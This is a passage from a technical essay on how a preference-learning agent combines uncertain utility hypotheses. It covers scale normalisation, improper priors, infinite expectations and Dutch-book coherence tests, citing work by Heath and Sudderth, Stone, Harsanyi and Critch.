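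Observing the person's choices may make the total weight finite. If $\beta=1$ under every hypothesis, the probability under hypothesis $k$ that the person picks the option they value less is below $e^{-2^k}$, which shrinks much faster than the scale grows. After the person chooses the concert once and the walk once, the total weight is finite and the first hypothesis has 85% of it. But if $\beta$ halves each time the gap doubles, every hypothesis predicts the same choice probabilities, so no record of choices can make the total finite.

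Putting an upper limit on the scales also solves the problem, since the sum of $P(h)\,s_h$ can't exceed that limit. The choice of limit may still matter a lot. If the designer replaces every gap above $2^{10}$ with $2^{10}$, the hypotheses up to number 10 still contribute equally to the sum, and all the later ones together contribute as much as one of them.

### A proper posterior with an infinite expectation

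Problems can also arise with a single pair of options, even if the utility difference is finite under every hypothesis. Suppose the prior was flat over the utility difference $x$, and the person has chosen the concert once and the walk once. The posterior is then proper and flat in the choice probability $\theta$. The posterior mean of $x$ is zero, so an agent that maximises expected $x$ is indifferent between the options.

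But suppose the designer measures the worth of an evening by its strength, $e^u$, on the grounds that people choose options in proportion to their strengths. The concert is then worth $e^x$ times as much as the walk. Since $e^x=\theta/(1-\theta)$, the expected ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}[e^x]=\int_0^1\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,d\theta=\infty.$$

By symmetry, the walk's expected worth is also infinite when measured in units of the concert. This problem might not show up in a computer calculation, because restricting $x$ to between $-R$ and $R$ gives a finite expected ratio of roughly $R-1$, which is 9 for a bound of 10 and 999 for a bound of 1,000.

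With $w$ choices of the concert and $l$ of the walk, the concert's expected worth is $w/(l-1)$ when $l$ is at least 2. It therefore becomes finite once the walk has been chosen twice, and the walk's expected worth becomes finite once the concert has been chosen twice. For steeper functions, it takes more opposing choices to make the expectation finite. The expectation of $e^{ax}$ is finite only when $l>a$, and that of $e^{x^2}$ is infinite for any number of choices because the likelihood falls only exponentially.

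Proper priors can have the same problem.

| Prior | Walks needed for a posterior | Walks needed for a finite expectation of $e^x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in utility difference | 1 (and at least one concert) | 2 (and at least one concert) |
| Jeffreys | 0 | 1 |
| Flat in choice probability | 0 | 1 |
| Normal in utility difference | 0 | 0 |

Even with the normal prior, the answer may mostly reflect the designer's assumptions. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected ratio before any choices are observed is $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$.

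Using $x$ itself would avoid all this, since $x$ has a finite mean whenever the formal posterior exists. This is reasonable, but computing expected utility from $x$ assumes that $x$ also describes how people weigh gambles. The Bradley-Terry model defines utilities by how often people choose one sure outcome over another, and those choices don't show how people weigh gambles.

Even when the expectation is finite, the choice of unit remains open and can change the decision. After observing two choices of the concert and two of the walk, an agent expects a concert to be worth 2 walks and a walk to be worth 2 concerts. It will pick the concert if it measures value in walks, and the walk if it measures value in concerts. Philosophers call this type of conflict a *two-envelopes problem*. More data reduce the conflict here (after a hundred choices of each, both expected ratios are about 1.01), but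 they can't reduce it when the hypotheses differ only in scale.

### Equal range and equal variance

The most studied proposals for a common scale come from work on moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which ethical theory is correct. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* judges these proposals by a principle of "equal say", which requires that theories with the same probability have the same influence on decisions.

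Setting every range to 1 is the simplest proposal. It makes loudness equal to probability, but it ignores everything between the best and worst options. In the article's example, a woman gives 1% probability to an absolute ban on lying and 99% to a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad under the ban as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under the utilitarian theory. She therefore shouldn't lie, and this would hold even if she gave the ban only 0.000001%.

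The article favours equalising the variance of utilities across options rather than their range. Suppose a person has 100 possible evenings, half sociable and half solitary. Under H1, every sociable evening is worth 1 and every solitary one 0. Under H2, one sociable evening is worth 1 and one solitary evening 0, while the other sociable evenings are worth 0.49 and the other solitary ones 0.51. If the agent equalises ranges and must choose between one of these other sociable evenings and one of the other solitary ones, it chooses the sociable one unless H2 has a probability above 98%. Equalising variances lowers that threshold to 88%, because utilities vary much less under H2 and the agent must stretch them about sevenfold relative to those under H1.

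There are two main arguments for normalising by variance. The first treats a utility function as a point with one coordinate per option. The point's Euclidean distance from the nearest utility function that is indifferent between all options is proportional to its standard deviation, so equal variance puts every hypothesis equally far from indifference. The second argument, borrowed from voting theory, concerns how much decisions would improve, by a hypothesis's own standard, if its probability rose slightly. Only variance normalisation makes this improvement equal for all hypotheses. Neither argument is decisive, because measuring distance by the largest gap between options leads back to equal range, and ignoring how much each decision matters leads to equalising the average gap between two options.

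Some other statistics fail the simpler test of giving a utility function and its mirror image equal weight. Suppose the designer rescales the hypotheses so that the gap between the best option and the average is the same for each. With three options, a hypothesis with one favourite, $(1,0,0)$, has a gap of $2/3$ before rescaling, while its mirror image with one dislike, $(0,0,-1)$, has a gap of $1/3$. The second is scaled up twice as much, so at equal probability the dislike counts for twice as much as the favourite.

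A more practical difficulty is that statistics depend on which options the designer lists. Suppose H1 and H2 are equally probable. The person's favourite evening is the concert under H1 and the walk under H2, and in both cases it is worth 1 more than each of the other two evenings. The table shows H2's share of the total weight in a choice between the concert and the walk.

| Options on the list | Equal range | Equal variance | Favourite always 1 above an early night |
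|---|---|---|---|
| Concert, walk, early night | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three equally good concerts, walk, early night | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Concert, walk, early night, dental operation | 17% | 15% | 50% |

In the last row, the operation is 1 worse than an early night under H1 and 9 worse under H2. Listing the operation makes the agent pick the concert, even though nobody is proposing an operation. Listing more concerts makes an agent that uses variance pick the walk. The methods agree in the top row because the two hypotheses are exact mirror images. Armstrong notes that in this case every method that normalises each function separately gives the same recommendation.

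*Statistical normalization methods* proposes weighting each option by how likely the decision-maker thought it was to come up before learning anything. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which considers an agent unsure of its own utility function, takes the statistics over the agent's possible policies instead. This avoids relying on an arbitrary list of outcomes, but the scale may change when the agent gains new abilities.

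Normalising utilities separately for each decision would be easier, but it can lead to cycles. Suppose three equally probable hypotheses rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. In a choice between two options, normalising to equal range or equal variance gives every hypothesis the same weight. The agent therefore follows the majority and picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

### Scales based on what the hypotheses are about

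A designer could instead choose a unit that has the same value under every hypothesis. Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, argues that theories with shared principles often allow precise comparisons, even if theories that differ widely do not. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* recommends human welfare as the fixed unit for comparing welfare across species, because we understand what welfare is worth through our own experiences.

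This method has an advantage over statistics because it allows more to be at stake under some hypotheses than others. If one hypothesis is that the person has a severe nut allergy and another is that they merely dislike nuts, giving the two equal influence on the decision would be a mistake. The final column of the table also shows that a fixed comparison doesn't change when the designer adds irrelevant options.

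But the result depends on which comparison the designer fixes. If the operation is 1 worse than an early night under both hypotheses, the walk's advantage under H2 shrinks to $1/9$, and H2 gets 10% of the weight instead of 50%. *Statistical normalization methods* gives a similar example with average utilitarianism, which values the average level of wellbeing, and total utilitarianism, which values the sum. Total utilitarianism dominates almost every real decision about population if the theories agree about worlds with one person, while average utilitarianism dominates if they agree about worlds with $10^{100}$ people.

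An unlikely hypothesis with enormous stakes can also determine the decision. The article describes someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a theory that permits a lie only if it does as much good as saving $10^{100}$ lives. If both theories value a life equally, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of lives. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* describes the position of Tomasik, who rejects the use of a common unit because numbers in different utility functions have meaning only within each function.

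Fallenstein and Stiennon think the problem is especially serious when an agent learns someone else's preferences. A utility function then only represents the other person's behaviour, and there is no standard basis for calling their preferences twice as strong under one hypothesis as under another. Fixing $\beta=1$ sets a scale by measuring utilities against the noise in choices, but how consistently someone chooses is a poor guide to how much the choice matters to them. Someone may take their red mug over the blue one 99% of the time and choose one job over another only 60% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the agent would conclude that the choice of mug matters about 11 times as much as the choice of job.

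When the hypotheses are all about one person, scaling their utility functions to agree on something concrete, such as how bad an hour of pain is, seems more defensible than scaling them to equal variance. The designer still has to justify the assumption that the hour matters equally under every hypothesis, because the person's choices can't test it.

### Why add the utilities at all?

Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, argue that any rational way to decide under moral uncertainty amounts to maximising a weighted sum. They start from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 about groups of people, and put moral theories in place of the people. Suppose each theory's preferences between gambles satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, and so do the decision-maker's. Suppose also that whenever every theory ranks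 one gamble at least as high as another, the decision-maker does too. This is a *Pareto condition*. The decision-maker's utility function must then have the form

$$U=c_0+\sum_i c_i\,u_i,\qquad c_i\ge0.$$

The theorem does not determine the weights $c_i$. Hänni and Popper note that, if a theory has probability $p_i$, one can multiply its utilities by $c_i/p_i$ and describe the same decisions as maximising expected utility. Each weight thus combines a theory's probability with the scale of its utilities, so any set of positive weights is compatible with any set of positive probabilities, given suitable scales.

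The requirement does rule out some methods, because the same weights must fit every decision. *Nash bargaining* picks the option that maximises the product of the theories' gains over the no-agreement outcome, with each gain raised to the power of the theory's probability. Rescaling a theory doesn't change this choice, but the choices made in different decisions can require different weights. Suppose two equally probable theories face outcomes worth $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where the first number is the value under theory 1 and the second under theory 2. Nash bargaining mixes the outcomes evenly, which fits only equal weights. If the outcomes are worth $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, it again mixes them evenly, which requires theory 2 to have twice the weight of theory 1. Normalising the theories separately for each decision fails for a similar reason.

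Harsanyi's result concerns a single decision, or several made without learning anything in between. For learning, Hänni and Popper rely on Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, who study a machine that serves several people with different beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had already proved the main result. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for everyone, judged by each person's own beliefs. Such a policy must maximise

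$$\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\text{observations})\,\mathbb{E}_i[u_i],$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that person $i$'s beliefs gave to what the machine has observed. The weights therefore shift towards whoever predicted the observations better.

Both papers illustrate this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that it will show green. With fixed equal weights, the robot always splits the cake, which is worth 20 to each. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice on red and to Bob on green, each expects $0.9\times30=27$. The shifting weights produce this policy. After red, Alice's and Bob's weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, so giving Alice everything has a weighted value of 27, compared with 20 for a split. If Alice and Bob had the same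 beliefs, the weights would never change.

Critch compares rewarding Alice with cake for a good forecast to settling a bet. He also mentions an interpretation in which the weights are beliefs about which utility function is "correct", though he calls the variable behind those beliefs a fiction. Hänni and Popper consider the second interpretation the useful one. They assume that moral theories agree on all empirical facts but predict different moral intuitions. For example, a theory that gives animals no moral weight may predict no guilt about killing one. The theorem then multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to the intuitions that occurred, as Bayes' rule would.

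The argument also applies to preference learning if choices replace intuitions, and it is arguably stronger there. Alice and Bob can each lose out even when the robot's policy is Pareto optimal. But an agent serving one person tries to satisfy a single set of values, and a policy that fails the Pareto condition would be worse for that person than some alternative, whichever hypothesis was true. The weights $w_iP_i$ are then the unnormalised loudnesses, updated by the likelihood of the person's choices.

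The theorem still allows one weight to be 1 and the rest 0, so an agent could commit to one hypothesis forever and ignore all evidence against it. Hänni and Popper show that switching to whichever theory is currently most probable generally fails. Some decisions may matter little under the currently most probable theory and a great deal under its rival, and others the reverse, so a different policy could do better by both theories.

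The updates also depend on how the hypotheses explain mistakes. Hänni and Popper imagine someone who feels that eating meat at dinner would be wrong, and later feels the same about a late-night snack. If both feelings could come from the same bias, the second adds little evidence. But the Bradley-Terry likelihood treats every choice as independent given the utilities, even the hundredth habitual choice of the concert.

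Both theorems cover only finitely many theories. An agent with infinitely many hypotheses also needs its weighted sum to converge, and proper probabilities alone don't guarantee that.

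## Betting tests for posteriors from improper priors

An agent can use a posterior produced by a flat prior in decisions like any other set of probabilities, but the beliefs may still be incoherent. Statisticians test for this by treating probabilities as prices. An agent that is 60% sure of something should be willing to buy or sell, for 0.60, a ticket that pays 1 if it is true. If a gambler can combine such trades into a guaranteed profit, the agent's beliefs conflict with one another, even if nobody bets.

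### De Finetti's test

Bruno de Finetti described the test in 1931. A bookie posts a price for every event and must accept bets of any size on either side. Suppose the person will spend the evening on either the concert or the walk, and the bookie's prices are 0.60 for a ticket on the concert and 0.50 for one on the walk. The gambler sells the bookie both tickets for 1.10, pays out 1 whatever happens, and keeps 0.10. At prices of 0.60 and 0.30, the gambler would buy both tickets instead. Eaton and Freedman (2004), in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors*, give the general result that, with finitely many outcomes, a gambler can make a Dutch book against a bookie exactly when the prices do not come from a probability distribution.

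If the prices come from a probability distribution, each bet has an expected gain of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of bets. A combination that made money in every case would have a positive expected gain, so no such combination exists.

Learning adds a second stage, which Freedman and Purves analysed in 1969. Somebody picks a hypothesis $\theta$ and draws data $x$ from it. The bookie and the gambler both see $x$, then the bookie posts prices and the gambler chooses the bets. The gambler now only has to gain on average under every hypothesis, and may lose on particular outcomes. Eaton and Freedman mention that some observers consider this a small variation on de Finetti's test, while others consider it subversive.

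An agent with a proper prior $\pi$ passes this version as well. If $G$ is the gambler's gain and $p(x)$ is the probability the agent gave to the data in advance, then

$$\int \mathbb{E}[G\mid\theta]\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta=\int \mathbb{E}[G\mid x]\,p(x)\,dx=0.$$

The right-hand integral is zero because every bet is fair at the agent's posterior, so the average gains on the left can't all be positive. With an improper prior, $p(x)$ has infinite total mass and these integrals may not exist, so the agent loses this protection.

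### A path built by rolling a die

In 1976 the statistician Mervyn Stone published an example in which the protection fails badly. Druilhet (2015) describes it in *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments*. Somebody rolls a four-sided die with faces $a$, $a^{-1}$, $b$ and $b^{-1}$ an unknown number of times and writes the results in a row, erasing any two adjacent results that are inverses of each other. The remaining results form a path $\theta$. One more roll, under the same rule, turns $\theta$ into a path $x$. The agent sees only $x$ and has to judge whether the last roll made the path longer or shorter.

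If $\theta$ is $ab$, then three of the four possible rolls make it longer and only $b^{-1}$ makes it shorter. The same is true of every path that isn't empty, so the chance of a longer path is 3/4. (An empty path always gets longer.)

Suppose the agent puts a flat prior on all paths and sees $x=ab$. The previous path was either $a$, which got longer, or one of $aba$, $aba^{-1}$ and $abb$, which got shorter. Each of the four leads to $ab$ with probability 1/4, and the flat prior weights them equally. The agent therefore assigns a probability of only 1/4 to the path having got longer. This probability is the same for every nonempty $x$, and it is 0 for an empty $x$.

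A gambler can buy a ticket on "longer" for at most 0.25 and will collect 1 at least three times in four, so the average gain is at least 0.50, whatever the path was.

Stone called this *strong inconsistency*. It occurs when, for some event $A$ and some fixed margin $\varepsilon>0$,

$$P(A\mid\theta)\;\ge\;P(A\mid x)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }\theta\text{ and every }x.$$

The general definition of strong inconsistency replaces the event with any bounded payoff. Eaton and Freedman prove that strong inconsistency is equivalent to a Dutch book in the two-stage test. If the inequality holds, the gambler makes a Dutch book by buying $A$ at the agent's price whatever the data. Conversely, a Dutch book is a payoff whose average is zero under the agent's posterior and at least $\varepsilon$ under every hypothesis.

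The weighting $e^{ax}$ over utility differences, which shifts the estimate by $a$, fails this test. With $a=2$, the agent is 98% sure after any single rating that the true difference is higher than the rating, but with normal noise this is true only half the time.

Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié distinguish this from *weak inconsistency*, where the gap is always positive but can be arbitrarily small. With the weighting $1+e^{x}$, the agent's probability for the same event is always above 50% but approaches 50% for very low ratings. Proper priors can approximate this prior well on average, in Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié's sense, but they can't do so for a strongly inconsistent prior. If an event has a margin of $\varepsilon$, then for any proper prior, the formal posterior and the proper prior's posterior differ by at least $\varepsilon$ in the probability of some event, on average over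 the data that the proper prior predicts.

For the die, that lower limit is one half. A flat prior over all paths of length up to $M$ is proper, so it must pass the test, and Druilhet shows how. Each extra step multiplies the number of paths by three, so about two thirds of the paths have the maximum length. With probability about 2/3, the agent then sees a path of length $M$ or $M+1$ and is certain that the last roll made it longer. In the other third of cases, it gives this probability 1/4, as before. The average is 3/4, as it should be. For any given path, the agent's probability is 1/4 once $M$ is large enough.

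Druilhet concludes that the problem comes more from the prior being flat than from its infinite mass. A statistician who thinks the path has some thousands of steps might set $M$ to a million to be safe. The answer would then be 1/4 for practically every path that could turn up, even though the prior is proper. The flat prior gives nine times as much weight to paths one step longer than $x$ as to paths one step shorter. An improper prior that gives every length the same total weight, split equally among paths of that length, leads to an answer of 3/4 for all but the shortest paths.

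### A Dutch book against a Jeffreys prior

Stone's example is artificial, but Eaton and Freedman found a Dutch book against a prior that Jeffreys recommended and many Bayesians adopted. The prior is for the unknown *covariance matrix* $\Sigma$ of $p$ quantities that jointly follow a normal distribution with mean zero. This matrix describes how much each quantity varies and how the quantities are related. The prior is proportional to $|\Sigma|^{-(p+1)/2}$.

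Suppose an agent records how far a person's ratings of a concert and a walk deviate from their known averages on three evenings. It then predicts the deviations on a fourth. Let $S$ be the sum of the squares of the three concert deviations, $Z$ the next concert deviation, and $T=Z/\sqrt{S}$. Eaton and Freedman's formulas for two quantities and three observations give

- $\sqrt3\,T$ a $t$ distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whatever the true covariance matrix is;
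- $\sqrt2\,T$ a $t$ distribution with 2 degrees of freedom according to the agent, whatever the data are.

The next concert deviation therefore exceeds $\sqrt S$ in size 18% of the time, but the agent always gives this a probability of 29%. A gambler can charge the agent 0.29 for a ticket that pays 1 if this happens, and expect to pay out 0.18. The two distributions agree when there is only one quantity, so adding the walk causes the error, even though the bet is only about the concert.

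Kocięcki (2011), in *Some Remarks on Consistency and Strong Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference*, reports a result by Eaton and Sudderth that every prior proportional to a power of $|\Sigma|$ leads to incoherent predictions in this model. He tries to partly defend the Jeffreys prior by proving that certain priors derived from a model's symmetries pass the betting test if the bets have the same symmetries. He grants that not everyone will accept this restriction. It seems hard to justify in a betting test, since a gambler who noticed the error above would have no reason not to exploit it.

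### Heath and Sudderth's definition of coherence

Heath and Sudderth (1976), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, extended the two-stage test to infinite sets of hypotheses and data. (The journal version appeared in 1978.) The gambler may combine finitely many betting systems. Each system specifies, for every possible $x$, an event concerning $\theta$ and a stake, and the stakes must stay below some limit. If $E_i(\theta)$ is the average gain from system $i$ under hypothesis $\theta$, the agent's posterior is *coherent* when no combination satisfies

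$$\inf_\theta\,[E_1(\theta)+\dots+E_n(\theta)]>0.$$

The infimum is the largest number that the total never falls below. A gambler who gains under every hypothesis still fails to make a Dutch book if the gains can be arbitrarily small.

Many flat priors pass the betting test. Heath and Sudderth's positive result covers *translation models*, where the data equal the unknown quantity plus noise whose distribution doesn't depend on it. For example, if a person directly rates the utility difference between two options, with normal noise, the flat prior gives a coherent posterior centred on the average rating. The theorem also covers an unknown mean and variance together, if the prior matches how the two combine.

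The proof requires large regions of hypotheses that hardly change under a shift, a property called *amenability*. The interval from 0 to 1,000 is such a region, because shifting it by 1 leaves 99.9% of it in place. The paths in Stone's example have no such regions. Most paths up to a given length have exactly that length, so adding a step moves a large share of them out of the region.

A flat prior can still fail in an ordinary setting where the noise grows with the quantity. In Heath and Sudderth's example, the unknown $\theta$ is positive and $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between $\theta/2$ and $3\theta/2$. We can think of $\theta$ as what a concert is worth to someone in pounds and $x$ as the figure they give when asked. They overstate the value half the time. With a flat prior on $\theta$, the posterior density is proportional to $1/\theta$ between $2x/3$ and $2x$, so the probability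 that they overstated it is

$$\frac{\log x-\log(2x/3)}{\log 2x-\log(2x/3)}=\frac{\log 1.5}{\log 3}=0.37.$$

The gambler pays 0.37 for a ticket that wins half the time. The improper prior $1/\theta$, which is flat in $\log\theta$, gives the ticket a probability of winning of exactly one half. The model is a translation model on the logarithmic scale.

*Coherent Inference from Improper Priors and from Finitely Additive Priors* (Heath and Sudderth, 1989) gives further conditions under which a formal posterior is coherent. According to Kocięcki, one criterion is that proper priors can approximate the posterior. He says this criterion is hard to check in practice.

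### Finitely additive priors and conglomerability

Heath and Sudderth's main theorem is that a posterior is coherent if and only if it is the posterior of a *finitely additive prior*. Such a prior has a total mass of one, and its probabilities add up correctly over finitely many cases but need not do so over infinitely many. One that resembles the flat prior can be obtained as a limit of uniform distributions between $-R$ and $R$ as $R$ grows. In the limit, every bounded range of utility differences has probability zero, while the whole line has probability one. If the line is divided into intervals of length 1, their probabilities therefore sum to zero instead of one.

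De Finetti accepted probabilities that are finitely but not countably additive. *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (2012) explains that he wanted to prove the rules of probability from coherence, which establishes only finite additivity. A gambler who can place infinitely many bets could still exploit an agent with such probabilities. If the agent gives each interval probability zero, it will give away a ticket that pays 1 if the true value falls in that interval. Once it has done this for every interval, it is certain to pay out 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* therefore treats the case for countable additivity as a separate argument.

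Treating an improper prior as a finitely additive probability loses information. *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) points out that the standard improper priors look the same under this treatment, since nearly all give density zero everywhere. Berti and Rigo (1994), in *Coherent Inferences and Improper Priors*, study the finitely additive priors that give probability zero to every set of finite mass under a given improper prior. Heath and Sudderth (1989) give an example of a finitely additive prior that has no posterior.

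If a probability is only finitely additive, an event's overall probability can lie outside the range of its conditional probabilities. A probability is *conglomerable* over a way of dividing up the possibilities if any event with at least a given probability in every part also has at least that probability overall. In Stone's example, "longer" has a probability of at least 3/4 given every $\theta$ and at most 1/4 given every $x$. Its overall probability can't satisfy both bounds, so conglomerability fails for at least one of the two divisions.

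Statisticians disagree about whether to require the rule. According to *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015), Williams follows de Finetti in not requiring it, whereas Walley requires it. The rule always holds when the number of parts is finite, which is why *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral-statistical reliability balance in scientific inference* (2023) calls it a relatively weak requirement. But requiring it for every division is demanding. *What is the plausibility of probability?* reports a proof that the probability must then be countably additive, which would exclude the flat finitely additive prior.

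*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states that if the rule fails, a Dutch book can be made from countably many bets, each of which looks favourable given its part of the division. An agent that learns from data has good reason to care about at least one division, the one that separates possibilities by what the agent might observe. If the rule fails for that division, the agent can know in advance that every possible observation will move its probability in the same direction. Heath and Sudderth's coherence prevents this because it requires posteriors to agree on average with the prior.

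### A ticket on the next choice

These definitions give different results when an agent learns from choices. Suppose an agent's prior on the utility difference between the concert (A) and the walk (B) is flat between $-R$ and $R$. After seeing the person choose the concert on one evening, the agent assigns a probability of about $1-1/R$ to the person choosing it again next time. The unbounded flat prior has no posterior here, but as $R$ grows, the price the agent would pay for a ticket that pays 1 if the next choice matches the first approaches 1.

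The agent never gains from this ticket. If the second choice matches the first, the agent gets its money back, and otherwise it loses 1. If $p$ is the person's chance of choosing A, the two choices differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the agent loses $2p(1-p)$ on average. An agent that waits for $n$ choices and buys the ticket only if they all agree loses $p^n(1-p)+(1-p)^np$ on average.

| True utility difference | Chance $p$ of A | Average loss with one choice | Average loss with five choices |
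|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00009 | 0.00005 |

The loss is positive for every finite utility difference, so the agent fails a strict test that forbids losing on average under every hypothesis. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié call this kind of failure weak inconsistency, but their definition assumes a proper posterior, so it applies here only to the agent's predictions.

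Eaton and Freedman's definition of a Dutch book applies to any rule for making predictions, and it requires an average gain of at least some fixed $\varepsilon$ for every $\theta$. The ticket does not meet this requirement, because $2p(1-p)$ approaches zero as $p$ approaches one. No other system of bets does either. As $p$ approaches one, the person becomes almost certain to choose A both times. After the first A, the agent is certain of a second, so every bet that is fair at the agent's prices gains nothing if the second A occurs. The gambler's average gain therefore approaches zero, and the agent passes this test.

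Heath and Sudderth's theorem implies that it also passes the betting test, since its prediction comes from a finitely additive prior. In the limit of the uniform distributions, the agent gives probability one half to a preference for the concert larger than any number we could name, and one half to an equally extreme preference for the walk. Someone with such preferences never changes their mind, so a ticket on them making the same choice again is worth 1.

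This makes passing the test a weak reason to favor a posterior. If the designer fixes the number of questions in advance, a record with both options in it has probability zero under the same finitely additive prior, so the agent could predict anything after such a record and still pass. For example, after five concerts and one walk, it could predict a 99% chance of the walk next time. The formal posterior's prediction of 83% for the concert is much more sensible, but both predictions pass the test.

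The agent avoids a Dutch book under the lenient definition only because the hypotheses include people with extremely large utility differences. If the designer is confident that no utility difference exceeds 2, the average loss on the first ticket is at least 0.21 under every remaining hypothesis, which is a Dutch book even under the lenient definition. The strict test seems more appropriate for this agent, because buying the ticket can only cost it money. But banning all weak inconsistency would also exclude priors such as $1+e^x$, which proper priors can approximate well.

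### The marginalisation paradox

In 1973 Dawid, Stone and Zidek published a different objection to improper priors, in which two agents with the same prior reach different conclusions from what seems to be the same evidence. Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist work through an early case from Stone and Dawid in *Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017).

Suppose an agent learns about a person's preferences by comparing how long they stay on walks and at concerts. The time $X$ at a concert and the time $Y$ on a walk have exponential distributions with rates $\theta\phi$ and $\phi$. The average walk is then $\theta$ times as long as the average concert visit, and $\phi$ scales both rates. The prior is flat in $\phi$ and proportional to $1/\theta$.

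The first agent sees both times. Integrating $\phi$ out of its posterior leaves a formula that depends only on the ratio $z=y/x$:

$$p(\theta\mid x,y)\propto\frac{1}{(\theta+z)^3}.$$

The second agent learns only the ratio. The distribution of $Z$ depends on $\theta$ but not $\phi$, so this agent leaves $\phi$ out of the calculation and gets

$$p(\theta\mid z)\propto\frac{1}{(\theta+z)^2}.$$

If the walk and the concert visit were equally long, the first agent assigns a 25% probability to walks being longer on average, and the second assigns 50%. But the first agent used only the ratio of the two times, so discarding the individual times should not have changed its answer.

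The statistician Dennis Lindley had based a 1965 textbook on a theory of probability that allows infinite mass. He retracted the idea in response to the paradoxes, writing that "impropriety must go".

Wallstrom, in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, rejects the step from "the answer depends only on the ratio" to "this is the answer given the ratio alone". With a proper prior, this step cancels a finite factor from the top and bottom of a fraction. Here the factor is infinite, and cancelling infinities can produce any answer. Wallstrom credits the physicist E. T. Jaynes with tracing the trouble to such infinities. But Jaynes tried to attribute the disagreement to differences in the two agents' prior information, while Wallstrom sees no reason to expect the agents to agree.

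Taraldsen and colleagues return to the theory Lindley had used, which Alfréd Rényi proposed in 1955. It treats conditional probabilities as basic. Under the flat prior, for every $n$, the utility difference is uniformly distributed between $-n$ and $n$ given that it lies in that range. The prior does not assign a probability to the difference lying in that range. In the example, the theory gives the first agent's formula for $\theta$ given both times, and the second agent's formula given the ratio and the pace $\phi$. Given the ratio alone, the masses are infinite and neither formula applies, so there is no contradiction.

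Rényi's theory also allows improper posteriors. After the person has chosen five concerts and no walks, an agent with a flat prior can keep the product of prior and likelihood without normalising it. Conditional on the utility difference being between $-1$ and 1, the agent is 91% sure that the person prefers the concert. If the person later chooses a walk, the agent reaches the same proper posterior as one that waited for all the data. This is a sound way to store evidence, but to act tonight the agent needs a probability that doesn't depend on a range somebody has to supply.

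In *On Bayes' theorem for improper mixtures* (2011), McCullagh and Han treat an improper prior as describing an infinite random collection of parameters, each with its own data, instead of one unknown parameter. For choices, we can imagine infinitely many people with utility differences scattered evenly along the whole line. An observer cannot record everyone, because infinitely many people always choose the same option. But only finitely many produce any given mixed record, and for them the formal posterior is an ordinary conditional distribution. This explains why the flat prior works after five concerts and one walk but not after five concerts alone. However, the posterior then describes someone picked out for having a mixed record, which is not the situation of an agent serving one particular person.

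None of these replies removes the bet. Whatever $\theta$ and $\phi$ are, the observed ratio $Z$ falls below $\theta$ half the time. The first agent gives this a probability of 25% after any data, so a gambler can buy a ticket for 0.25 and win half the time. The first agent's posterior is therefore strongly inconsistent, even though neither Wallstrom's argument nor Rényi's theory rules it out. McCullagh and Han say that their interpretation does not guarantee coherence. Changing the prior on $\phi$ from flat to $1/\phi$ solves the problem. Both agents then say 50%, and after taking logarithms the model is a translation model with a flat prior.

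*Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?* returns to proper priors, on the grounds that an unbounded prior for $\phi$ is at best a convenient approximation. It gives $\phi$ the density $\lambda e^{-\lambda\phi}$, which makes the first agent's posterior proportional to $1/(\theta x+y+\lambda)^3$. This posterior depends on the individual times as well as their ratio. Dropping $\lambda$ restores the original formula, but a small $\lambda$ does not make this safe, because it also means that the agent expects a fast pace and short times. Under this prior, the walk is more than nine times as long as $\lambda$ in only 10% of cases. As with the die, the approximation is good mainly for data that the proper prior makes unlikely.

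### Bets on what a person values

Heath and Sudderth's game ends when a master of ceremonies reveals $\theta$ so that the bookie and the gambler can settle their bets, but nobody can reveal a utility function.

Bets on future choices avoid the problem, since the person eventually goes to the concert or on the walk. But such bets test only the agent's predictions. The two agents described earlier both saw the person choose five concerts and one walk. Their different theories of behaviour left one 97% sure and the other 50% sure that the person valued the concert more. Both predict another concert with a probability of 83%, so a gambler can't profit from their disagreement if every bet is settled by observing choices. A Dutch book can reveal errors in the identified part of a hypothesis, such as the choice probabilities, but not in the rest.

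A designer could let something else settle the bet, such as what the person says after long reflection. The agent's probability would then be about that future statement. Treating it as the truth about the person's values is a further assumption that the bet cannot test.

Betting prices reveal probabilities only if the prize has the same value whichever hypothesis is true. An agent that cares only about satisfying the person's preferences has no such prize. In the example with probabilities of 90% and 10% and utility gaps of 1 and 20, suppose the agent trades in favourite evenings. It would pay up to 0.69 of an evening for a ticket that pays one evening if the second hypothesis is true. That price equals the hypothesis's loudness rather than its 10% probability. The agent would still pass the betting tests, because loudnesses follow the same rules as probabilities.

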